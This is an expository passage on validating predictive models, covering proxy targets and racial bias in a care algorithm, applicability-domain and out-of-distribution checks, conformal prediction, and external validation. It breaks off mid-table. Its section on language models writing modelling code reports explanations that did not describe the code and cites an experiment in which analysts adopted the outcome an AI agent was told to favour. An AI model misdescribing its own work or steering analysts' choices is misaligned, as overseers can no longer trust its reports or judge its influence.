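All of this assumes that the model predicts the right thing. The clinic's model predicts emergency admissions, which the calls are meant to prevent. Many developers cannot match target and purpose so closely and have to use a proxy target. A model can pass every check on its inputs and still lack construct validity, which is the degree to which it predicts what its users intend it to predict.

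The care-management algorithm from the first section, which predicted cost instead of illness, is the standard example. At the hospital studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for a programme with extra nursing and appointments. Primary care doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

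A calibration check would have found little wrong with the algorithm. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because the disparity was in the outcome the algorithm predicted. A check on incoming records would not have prevented the problem either, because the patients were of the kind the algorithm was meant for and their insurance claims were ordinary.

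To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's own data in the same way but with different targets. They then looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores:

| Target | Share of this group who were Black | Share of all costs from this group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of spending somewhat less accurate. The 46.5% quoted earlier is higher because it comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones based on their actual illnesses, information no model would have in advance.

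Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, which makes the algorithm, called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data besides cost to select patients. Hospitals are supposed to do this, and doctors at this one did review patients before enrolling them, but their review made little difference to the share of Black patients selected. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. *Common healthcare algorithm biased*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias beyond this hospital by repeating the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients.

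A careful answer to the question about the decision, one of the six, would have revealed the proxy, because the programme was deciding whom to help manage their illnesses while the model predicted who would cost the most. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* similarly asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A vendor could have answered yes in good faith, since sick people cost more on average. Reducing costs was also one of the programme's aims, so choosing cost as the target was not absurd.

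A stricter condition would require the hospital to compare the average number of chronic conditions in Black and White patients whose scores are near the cut-off before it uses the score to select patients. If the averages differed by more than an agreed amount, the hospital would not use the score for this purpose. The hospital already holds the diagnoses, so it could make this comparison before enrolling anyone.

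*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more pessimistic. It argues that a conventional evaluation of construct validity would have found the algorithm valid, because cost is well measured and reliable. That may well be true of an evaluation that looked only at cost, or only at the average patient. But comparing illness between groups with the same score also tests construct validity, and the researchers found the problem that way.

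### Testing for the wrong target

That comparison needs a good measure of what the model should predict, and often none exists. A law school, for example, wants students who will thrive but has only their grades and exam results. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. The evaluator names one or more acceptable outcomes and an "impermissible" one that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The test checks whether the model's scores predict the acceptable outcomes better than the impermissible one.

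The evaluator first uses held-out data to recalibrate the scores separately for each outcome, then calculates how far each recalibrated prediction was from the truth for every person. Finally, the evaluator runs a significance test to check whether the errors are reliably larger for the impermissible outcome. If they are, the model passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

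Coston tried this on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but not for race, which it predicted better than any of the acceptable outcomes for 91% of students. A second version, trained to hide race, also failed.

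The race result is less clear than it looks because 93% of the students in these data were white. After recalibration, even an uninformative score would give every student a 93% chance of being white, which is nearly right for 93% of them. For first-year grades, split at the median, an uninformative score would give every student a 50% chance, which is a large error for all of them. Coston recalibrates the scores to stop such differences from distorting the comparison, but a lopsided outcome is still easier to guess after recalibration. The c-statistics are better evidence, since they do not depend on how common an outcome is. The model's c-statistic was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict. These results give reason to worry about this model, but a deployer should be careful about using the test on outcomes that differ greatly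 in frequency.

A fixed pass mark reintroduces false precision. Coston also tested COMPAS, a score for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some critics reject this use however well the score performs. With race as the impermissible outcome, the p-value was 0.0255 and the limit was 0.025. A rule that barred any model without a pass would have barred COMPAS by 0.0005, and the same rule might have allowed it with slightly more data. Coston does not recommend treating a pass as permission to deploy. A model could predict arrests better than it predicts race and still be a poor guide to crime, because many crimes never lead to an arrest. When a model repeatedly fails with plenty of data, she advises reconsidering the choice of target before adjusting the model.

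### How developers choose a target

Developers may not regard the choice of target as a limitation to report. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turned vague ideas such as "healthcare need" into something a model could predict. The data scientists mostly worked from the data they had, and validity was one of five things they aimed for, along with simplicity, ease of prediction, portability and modest demands on resources. Some replaced targets that proved too hard to predict. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a deployer could usefully ask which other targets the developer tried and why they dropped them.

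Analysts can now also leave the choice to a large language model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictive models in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each case the right target was what would happen to a person without help. For example, child-welfare hotline staff need to know how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody investigates. The hotline's records include children whose risk may have changed because of an investigation, so one remedy is to fit the model only to uninvestigated cases. The table shows how often the code used an acceptable method.

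| Request | Language models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on the target | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance on the target | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how past decisions affect outcomes | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how past decisions affect outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |

When the request specified the target, the assumptions and the method, both groups reached 99% or more. The explanations did not reliably describe the code they came with. With no guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but included code that did not account for this. But many of these responses warned that the code predicted something else, so an analyst who read closely would have known.

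Zhang and Coston used partly synthetic records and did not run the code. Another language model did most of the scoring, though it agreed with a human scorer on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models in the main check. Zhang and Coston did not study whether analysts would catch the errors. They cite an Anthropic experiment that gives some reason to doubt that they would, in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

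Zhang and Coston advise stating in the request what the model should predict, which column records the outcome and which people to train on, then checking the code against that statement. A deployer could require the same written statement from any developer, whether or not a language model wrote the code. Such a statement would not by itself prevent the use of a bad proxy. In the healthcare task, Zhang and Coston set the target as a patient's expected cost without the programme. They note that cost is an imperfect proxy for need, and code that met their standard would still have ranked patients by cost.

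## Checking whether a new case resembles the training data

A minimum age of 18 restricts only one predictor. Most models have many predictors, and a patient can have an ordinary value for each of them even if the combination appears nowhere in the training data. Software can look for such patients by comparing each new record with the training records and withholding the prediction if they differ too much. The range of inputs within which a model's predictions should be reliable is called its applicability domain, a term from chemistry.

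### Chemical toxicity models

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs) to predict properties of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. Various chemical regulations allow these predictions as evidence. Often nobody has tested the substance itself, so regulators need a way to tell whether a model built on other substances applies to it.

In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany a QSAR meant for regulatory use. One of them, listed in *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), is "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds instructions for officials who assess individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable ones. If a substance is clearly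 outside the domain, the official should disregard the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as an experiment being technically impossible. If the substance is inside, the official moves on to other checks, such as how well the model performed on similar substances. If it is near the boundary, those other checks decide whether the prediction is acceptable.

These instructions amount to a condition of use, but the framework does not prescribe a method for setting the domain's boundary. It also notes that a narrower domain generally improves a model's measured performance, so a developer could raise the figures by excluding substances that are hard to predict.

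Some developers do not define a boundary. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid hormone disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 models, about 37% of the total. The scope of some was still fairly obvious. For example, one research group built two models from 22 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial pollutants, and applied them to the rest of the family. Software could not guess, as a chemist could, that these models were only for PCBs.

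### Ranges and leverage

The simplest check records the lowest and highest training value of each predictor and rejects any case with a value outside that range. Anyone can verify the result by hand. FRAX has similar limits on age, but it substitutes the nearest allowed age instead of rejecting the case.

A range check tests each variable separately, so it misses unusual combinations. Suppose the invented clinic adds the number of regular medicines to its model and trains it on patients aged 18 to 95 who take between 0 and 15 medicines. A 19-year-old who takes 14 passes both checks, even if every training patient with that many medicines was over 60. A convex hull check would reject this patient because it accepts only cases inside the tightest outline without dents around the training cases. That outline cuts off empty corners but still includes any empty space in the middle. *Scikit-fingerprints*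 (2026), a software library for chemists, includes both methods among its eleven domain checks, along with the leverage and nearest-neighbour checks described below.

Leverage measures how far a case is from the centre of the training data, relative to how widely the data are spread. Take a model with one predictor and ten training cases, whose values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Their mean is 5.5, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 82.5. The leverage of a new case with value *x* is

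h(x) = 1/10 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5

The average leverage of the training cases is 2/10, because fitting a straight line to ten cases means estimating two quantities, a slope and a constant. A common warning level is three times the average, or 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. For new cases at 8 and 15,

h(8) = 0.1 + 6.25/82.5 = 0.18

h(15) = 0.1 + 90.25/82.5 = 1.19

The case at 8 passes and the case at 15 fails. The limit is about 11.9, so this check accepts some values that a range check would reject.

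*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) gives the general formula for leverage with several predictors, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where *x* holds the new case's values and *X* is the table of training values. This version accounts for how predictors vary together. If older patients usually take more medicines, the 19-year-old's leverage will be higher than you would expect from their age or their medicines alone.

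Leverage doesn't detect a gap in the centre of the training data. If the ten training values were 1 to 5 and 16 to 20, a new case at the mean, 10.5, would have the lowest possible leverage, 0.1, even though the nearest training values are 5.5 away. Similarly, if a hospital trained a model only on children and pensioners, a 40-year-old would easily pass a leverage check.

*SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, a set of models for predicting harm to the skin, uses a simpler measure of distance from the centre for some of its inputs. The cut-off is the distance of the farthest training compound, so a single outlier in the training data would loosen the check for every later case. In the example with values from 1 to 10, this method would reject a case at 11, which leverage accepts. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012)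 tested several methods on existing chemical datasets and concluded that the choice of threshold matters a lot.

### Neighbours and density

A nearest-neighbour check calculates the average distance from the new case to the few training cases most like it, rather than the distance to the centre of the training data. A large average means the case is unlike the training data. The table compares the checks on the examples above, using three neighbours for the nearest-neighbour check.

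| New case | Training values | Within range? | Leverage (limit 0.6) | Average distance to three nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 to 10 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 1 to 10 | No | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 1 to 10 | No | 1.19 | 6.0 |
| 10.5 | 1 to 5 and 16 to 20 | Yes | 0.10 | 5.8 |

Only the neighbour distance shows the problem with the last case. For molecules, chemists often use Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 30 features, another has 40 and they share 20, they have 50 distinct features between them, so the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4.

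Someone has to decide what counts as close to the training data. If a benefit agency's model uses age in years and income in pounds, income will dominate the distances unless the developer rescales it. Two people who match on the three predictors that matter can also look far apart if the record contains fifty irrelevant ones.

A density check estimates how crowded the training data are around the new case. Kernel density estimation places a small hill over each training case and adds up the heights of the hills at the new case. A low total can mean that the case lies beyond the edge of the data or in a gap. The developer has to choose the width of the hills, since hills that are too narrow make almost every new case look isolated and hills that are too wide hide the gaps. With many predictors, training cases are sparse almost everywhere, so the estimate becomes unreliable.

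*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) developed a density-based method for determining where models of materials apply. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used such a method to screen candidate materials by how tightly they hold their electrons. The researchers first decided which predictions counted as out of domain, then set the cut-off by comparing possible thresholds with that decision. Predictions became less accurate, and the model's error bars less reliable, as candidates became less similar to the training data. A hospital that relied on error bars to identify doubtful predictions could therefore find the error bars least reliable for its most unusual patients.

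### Disagreement and conformal prediction

The checks so far use only the inputs. Another check compares the predictions of several models of the same kind, each trained on a different random sample of the training records. If five versions of the clinic's model predict a patient's risk as 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22%, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. If they predict 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the standard deviation is 21.5 points, and the average of 30% deserves little trust.

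Several models' predictions can also agree and still be wrong, since the models share their training data and usually their form. Fifty models fitted to Chicago's pre-pandemic passenger numbers would probably all have predicted normal numbers for a day in June 2020.

A single model can instead estimate the variance of its own predictions. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) used this method for molecules that bind to certain radioactive metals. Most of the predictions with the largest errors fell outside the domain this method defined.

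Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a prediction, using the model's past mistakes. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. Suppose the clinic wants to predict how many days an admitted patient will stay in hospital, and it has records of 199 earlier patients. It could calculate a 95% margin as follows:

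1. Fit the model to 100 of the patients and hold back the other 99.
2. Predict the stay of each held-back patient and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95.
4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction.

If the 95th smallest error is 3 days and the model predicts a stay of 5 days, the interval is 2 to 8 days. The method works with any model, though a poor one will have wide intervals. It requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that the patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any of 100 ranks, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the others.

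The basic version is a poor domain check because it gives every patient the same margin of 3 days. Other versions widen the interval where errors tend to be larger, and a deployer could refuse any case whose interval exceeds a fixed width. For a yes-or-no outcome, the output is a set of possible answers, and a set containing both yes and no is a sensible reason to withhold a prediction. However, the guarantee fails if the patients come from a different population, which is the situation a domain check is supposed to detect.

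### Comparisons of the methods

Khurshid and colleagues compared eleven measures of similarity to the training data on five public datasets about house prices in California and Boston, energy use in buildings, abalone and red wine. They trained regression models on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the remaining 30%. For each measure, they sorted the test cases from most to least similar and added them one at a time until the average error passed a set limit. The share of cases added by that point is the measure's coverage. The table shows four of the measures.

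| Measure | California | Boston | Energy | Abalone | Wine | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | 48% | 68% | 75% | 67% | 53% | 62% |
| Leverage | 68% | 60% | 27% | 58% | 27% | 48% |
| Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 36% | 72% | 30% | 54% | 40% | 46% |
| CORREL | 1% | 7% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

CORREL also uses a group of models, but it looks for a training case on which their predictions follow a pattern similar to the one for the new case. Disagreement among models did best on average, but leverage did better on the California houses and neighbour distance did better on the Boston houses. A developer would therefore have to test the options on their own data.

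Khurshid and colleagues also tested a Bayesian neural network, which treats its weights as uncertain and so produces a spread of predictions. When the same network made the predictions and measured their reliability, its coverage was 68%. This does not show that the network measures reliability better than the other methods do, because coverage also depends on how accurate the predictions are. The error limit was also a matter of judgement.

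The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, which is a more basic problem for deployers. The study shows how well each measure separates accurate predictions from inaccurate ones within a dataset, but it is weaker evidence of whether any measure would flag a patient from a very different hospital.

*ToxLens* (2026) divided test molecules into four equal groups by their similarity to the nearest training molecule. Across its toxicity models, the average c-statistic rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar, and calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.08. The pattern varied by type of toxicity. For one test of whether a molecule acts on the oestrogen receptor, the c-statistic rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but it changed little for the Ames test, which detects mutations. Some other results did not rise steadily with similarity, partly because the groups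 contained few toxic molecules.

*ADMET-EvO* (2026), an AI system that builds models of how the body handles drugs, also had lower errors on molecules more similar to its training data. It uses this similarity to set thresholds for withholding predictions. The similarity check needs no measured outcome, so a developer can apply it before any experiment on the new molecule.

A deployer can also use a domain check to find where published performance figures apply. Environmental scientists often train models on measurements from some places, then use the models to map a larger area. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) shows that the usual tests overstate the map's accuracy when it extends to conditions unlike those in the training data. Restricting the map to an "area of applicability", based on distance from the training data, brought the test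 results closer to the map's true accuracy. The restriction excluded places where the test results were misleading, but did not make individual predictions more accurate.

Any measure needs a cut-off. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* judges each method by how much removing out-of-domain cases improves performance and by how many chemicals remain. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods to Evaluate Cardiotoxicity* ran five checks and considered discarding a chemical only if all five placed it outside the domain. That rule keeps more predictions, but it would also keep the case at 10.5 in the table above, which passes the range and leverage checks. A hospital could instead refuse a patient who fails any check, but it would then refuse more patients. If it has outcomes for both accepted and refused patients, it can compare the two rules by their net benefit.

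### Familiar cases with bad predictions

None of these measures detects error directly. Khurshid and colleagues stress that the measures track accuracy only on average, so some cases inside the domain will have larger errors than some outside it.

In the straight-line example, suppose the outcome is exactly twice the predictor for all ten training cases. The model then predicts 30 for a new case at 15. That prediction is exactly right, despite a leverage of 1.19, if the relationship continues beyond 10, but it is 10 too high if the outcome levels off at 20. The training data are identical in both situations, so no calculation based on them can show which one applies.

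A record can also resemble the training data but lack a fact that affects the patient's outcome. Two of the clinic's patients may have the same age and history, but one has just started chemotherapy, which the model does not include. Their records are equally close to the training data. The cost-based algorithm in the previous section also misjudged patients who resembled its training data, on a larger scale.

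Refusing unfamiliar cases can discard useful predictions. In *ToxLens*, the average c-statistic for the molecules least similar to the training data was 0.77, well above chance. Whether to use such predictions depends on what the deployer would do without them. A chemist may be able to test the molecule instead, but a doctor in a small clinic may have nothing better than a slightly unreliable score.

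### What detection theory rules out

Machine learning researchers call recognizing unfamiliar cases "out-of-distribution detection". In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether a procedure can learn to do this from familiar cases alone. They call the task learnable if some procedure approaches the best rule available to it as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations considered.

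Separating familiar cases from unfamiliar ones is not learnable if the two populations can be anything at all. This assumes only that the procedure has more than one possible way of separating them. The populations may overlap. A 70-year-old at the clinic and a 70-year-old in a hospice can have identical records, and the best way to handle such a record depends on how often each kind of patient appears. The training data contain no hospice patients, so they can't be used to estimate this.

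Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for populations that never overlap. It has three assumptions:

- For every possible case, the procedure has at least one rule that would label it unfamiliar.
- The rules have finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of cases they can divide in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many distinct cases a rule can accept as familiar.

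Many ordinary neural networks meet these assumptions when their inputs can take infinitely many values. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for detectors that rank cases by familiarity, using the c-statistic to measure performance. For populations that do not overlap, they assume that any case could rank last, that the rankings have limited flexibility and that there are enough possible cases relative to that flexibility.

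Even given these theorems, detection can be learnable if the number of possible records is finite, the populations do not overlap, and the procedure can choose from almost every conceivable rule. The clinic's original model uses only a patient's age and whether they had a hospital stay last year, so patients aged 18 to 95 can produce only 156 different records (78 ages times two answers). Software could list the combinations in the training data and refuse the rest, and with enough patients the list would be nearly complete. The same approach would not work for a questionnaire with 30 yes-or-no answers, which has more than a billion possible combinations.

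*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a less demanding definition, in which the amount of data needed may depend on the populations. It shows that a lack of overlap is still not enough, but that detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance from the familiar population. The procedure then amounts to a nearest-neighbour check, which accepts a new case only if it lies within that distance of a training case. If the familiar population also has a known maximum width, one amount of training data is enough for all the populations considered.

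A deployer can't confirm that cases which haven't arrived yet will be the required distance from the training data. But the deployer can test whether a check catches particular kinds of unfamiliar case, such as children's records or blurred photographs. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms.

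### Coverage for an individual

The conformal guarantee of 95% coverage is an average over all patients. Barber and colleagues point out that it can hold even if the intervals are wrong for every patient under 25, for example if under-25s are 5% of patients and the intervals are right for everyone else. A 20-year-old who hears "95%" from a doctor would reasonably expect it to apply to people like them.

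A stronger guarantee would be 95% coverage for each possible set of patient characteristics. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no method can give useful intervals with this guarantee if it must hold for every possible relationship between characteristics and outcomes, because the intervals would have infinite average length at almost every set of characteristics. The result applies to finite training data and to characteristics measured so finely that no exact record has a positive probability of recurring. Without further assumptions, patients with one exact set of characteristics could have very different outcomes from all patients with similar characteristics, and a finite sample would probably include no one with that exact set.

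Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall would meet it. Even if all the misses occurred in one group containing 10% of patients, that group's miss rate would be 0.5%/10%, or 5%. But these intervals are usually much too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, again assuming that exact records do not recur and that the guarantee must hold for every distribution.

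Guarantees are still possible for groups that the developer names in advance. The clinic could hold back some under-25s, calculate their margin of error separately and guarantee 95% coverage for them as a group. It would need at least 19 of them, because the method returns an infinite interval with fewer. Barber and colleagues show that the groups can also overlap, and that the intervals can stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

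Developers can get closer to individual guarantees by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but these guarantees hold only as the amount of data grows without limit. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes newer methods that relax the guarantee or add other assumptions. A hospital buying a model could ask for coverage results for specific groups, and it should be suspicious of a vendor who promises 95% coverage for every patient without stating assumptions.

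### What happens to refused cases

A domain check reduces harm only if someone deals with the cases it rejects. A patient in a clinic still needs a decision when the check rejects their case, whereas a chemist can often put a doubtful compound aside. The materials study likewise gave out-of-domain candidates a low priority for expensive follow-up.

Google's system for diabetic eye screening in Thailand, for example, examines photographs of the back of the eye for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. In the existing process, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues report that nurses varied in their ability to make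 these assessments.

The eye-screening system that Beede and colleagues studied rejected poor-quality photographs, which is a kind of domain check. This was safer than guessing from a blurred image, but a rejection did not show whether the eye was healthy. A nurse can then take another photograph, ask an ophthalmologist to look at the first one or refer the patient, all of which take time. Photograph quality can depend on the room and the camera as well as the eye, so the same cut-off may create far more work at one clinic than at another. The researchers found that social and environmental factors in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. A developer who tested the system only on clear photographs would have learned little about these effects.

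*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand, analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The rule was to refer patients who had signs of eye disease, poor eyesight or images that the system could not grade, and 2,412 (31.5%) were referred. Specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure. This protected patients well, but a programme that does this saves little specialist time. The combined referral figure does not show how much of the extra work came from ungradable images.

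*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists more objective decisions about which images are ungradable as one advantage of AI. Consistency helps a clinic plan, since staff can predict which photographs the system will reject, but it does not show that the cut-off is in the right place. A strict cut-off could consistently send healthy people on long journeys to a specialist.

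Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the invented clinic adds a domain check that refuses 100 of the 1,000 patients. Of the 100 patients who will be admitted, the check refuses 20, including 8 the model would have flagged. The model flags 72 of the remaining 80, so its reported sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. But it now finds 72 admissions instead of 80, so the clinic identifies fewer than before unless staff find at least 8 of the 20 among the refused patients. A developer should therefore report the share of cases refused and the outcomes of those patients alongside the accuracy figures for accepted cases.

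The check is more likely to refuse patients from groups with few training records because they look unfamiliar, so these patients may wait longer or depend more often on whatever the clinic did before it had the model. That may still be better for them than a bad prediction, but the deployer can find out only by recording refusals by group and following up on what happened to those patients. If refusals become more common overall, the whole patient population may be drifting away from the training data, which checking one patient at a time will not show.

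## Testing a model in other places and at later times

Domain checks do not use outcomes. To find out whether predictions come true, researchers do validation, which means comparing the predictions with what later happened to people. How useful a good result is to a deployer depends on which people the researchers studied.

| Kind of validation | Who the model is tested on | What a good result leaves open |
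|---|---|---|
| Internal | People from the same source as the training data | Whether the model works anywhere else |
| Internal-external | Each of several places in turn, with a model fitted to the others | Whether it works in places unlike all of those |
| External, later time (temporal) | Later people from the same place | Whether it works elsewhere, or after the test ends |
| External, other place (geographical) | People from a place that supplied no training data | Whether it works at the next place |

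### From internal to external validation

Testing a model on the same records used to fit it usually overstates how well it performs. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They built a model of death within 28 days from 14 predictors, 10 of which were noise unrelated to survival. Fitted to all the patients, the model had a c-statistic of 0.815. When they fitted it to small samples of these patients and tested it on the same samples, the c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Such a model has picked up chance patterns in the sample along with real ones, which statisticians call overfitting.

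Internal validation corrects for overfitting. Many developers set aside a random part of their records as a test set, but Collins and colleagues generally advise against this. It leaves less data for fitting and often too little for testing, and a disappointed developer can split the records again until the result improves. Bootstrapping uses every record for both purposes:

1. Fit the model to all the records and note its c-statistic on them, say 0.80.
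2. Draw a random sample of the same size from the records, allowing the same patient to come up more than once.
3. Fit a new model to that sample by the same procedure.
4. Take the new model's c-statistic on the sample and subtract its c-statistic on the original records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times and average the differences.
6. Subtract that average from the figure in step 1.

If the average difference is 0.04, the corrected c-statistic is 0.76. This figure applies to new patients from the same source, so if all the records come from one hospital, it doesn't show how well the model would perform at another.

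A test on later patients is closer to real use, since every deployed model predicts for people who arrive after its training data end. But a developer who splits one dataset by date must either fit the model to the older records, which leaves out the best information about current care, or fit it to the newer ones, which leaves only out-of-date records for the test. Collins and colleagues would prefer that the developer use all the data to build the model and that other researchers test it afterwards.

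Developers with data from several places can use internal-external cross-validation. They fit the model to data from all but one place, test it on the place left out, and repeat this for every place. ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, was tested this way with 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. The c-statistic was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This is good evidence that the model would perform similarly in another UK region, but weaker evidence for a hospital abroad, because all nine regions shared a health service and a pandemic.

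External validation of a finished model can show that it performs worse than its reputation suggests. When Collins and a colleague tested the Framingham score for cardiovascular risk, its predictions were systematically wrong and it had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. Researchers can also deliberately test a model on people who differ from those in its training data. For example, testing an adult model on children would replace the stated limitation "not tested in children" with a measured error.

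However, a poor external validation can mislead. Some journals refuse to publish a new model without external validation, and Collins and colleagues think this encourages researchers to use whatever dataset is convenient, even if it is small or its patients are unlike those the model is for.

### The case against calling a model "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, extend the first section's objection to the word "validated". They argue that a single study cannot establish that a model is externally valid, because it covers one group of patients, measured in one way at one time. They also criticise the habit of calling a model validated because its c-statistic exceeded 0.7 or 0.8, a rule for which they find no scientific basis.

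Evidence that patients differ from place to place includes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model tested ranked patients better at the cancer centres. Even among Italian cancer centres, patients' ages and tumour sizes varied from one centre to the next.

In a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c-statistic was 0.76 in the data the developers had used and 0.64 in external validation. About a third of that fall came from the choice of test patients. The researchers used data from clinical trials, whose participants tend to resemble each other and are therefore harder to rank by risk. After adjustment for this, the median was 0.68. That third still matters to a deployer, because a model will have the same difficulty in a specialist clinic whose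 patients are all old and ill.

The most troubling example concerns measurement. Researchers trained a model to detect hip fractures using 17,587 X-ray images from several sites and tested it on a random selection of the patients. They then compared patients with and without fractures who were increasingly similar in other ways:

| Patients compared | c-statistic |
|---|---|
| All test patients | 0.78 |
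| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the request | 0.52 |

The last figure is close to chance. The model had apparently learned which scanners and kinds of request were associated with fractures, and little about the fractures. A random split could not reveal this because the same scanners produced the training and test images. The model might still score 0.78 at the original hospitals while their scanners and routines stayed the same, but a new hospital would have no reason to expect that score.

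More careful measurement can also make predictions worse, because the model's weights were fitted to less careful measurements. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. Clinicians who recorded higher shares had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

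Time adds to these differences. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, overestimated the risk by a growing margin between 2001 and 2011.

The conclusion that no model is ever finally validated is in one sense trivial, since no test can guarantee future results. Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistently good results from tens of varied settings would be reassuring. Their argument is useful because it documents how much performance varies between settings, which differs greatly from model to model. ISARIC 4C ranked patients about equally well across nine regions. Calibration is usually less stable, as another COVID-19 model shows.

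### What to expect at the next site

Researchers tested that model, which predicts death in hospital, on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The ratio of actual deaths to predicted deaths, called observed over expected, averaged 0.65, so the model predicted too many deaths. The 95% prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89.

A prediction interval estimates the range in which a new site's result will probably fall. A hospital at one end of this interval would have 23 deaths for every 100 the model predicted, and a hospital at the other end would have 189. If the model is off by the same proportion at every level of risk, patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have a true risk of 2.3% in the first hospital and 19% in the second, so no single treatment threshold would suit both.

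Many studies report only a confidence interval for the average, which is much narrower. To see why, suppose a model's true c-statistic averages 0.70 across sites, with a standard deviation between sites of *τ* = 0.05. If researchers test it at *k* large sites, the standard error of the average is *τ*/√*k*, and the two intervals are roughly

confidence interval = 0.70 ± 2 × τ/√k

prediction interval = 0.70 ± 2 × √(τ² + τ²/k)

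| Sites tested | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for the next site |
|---|---|---|
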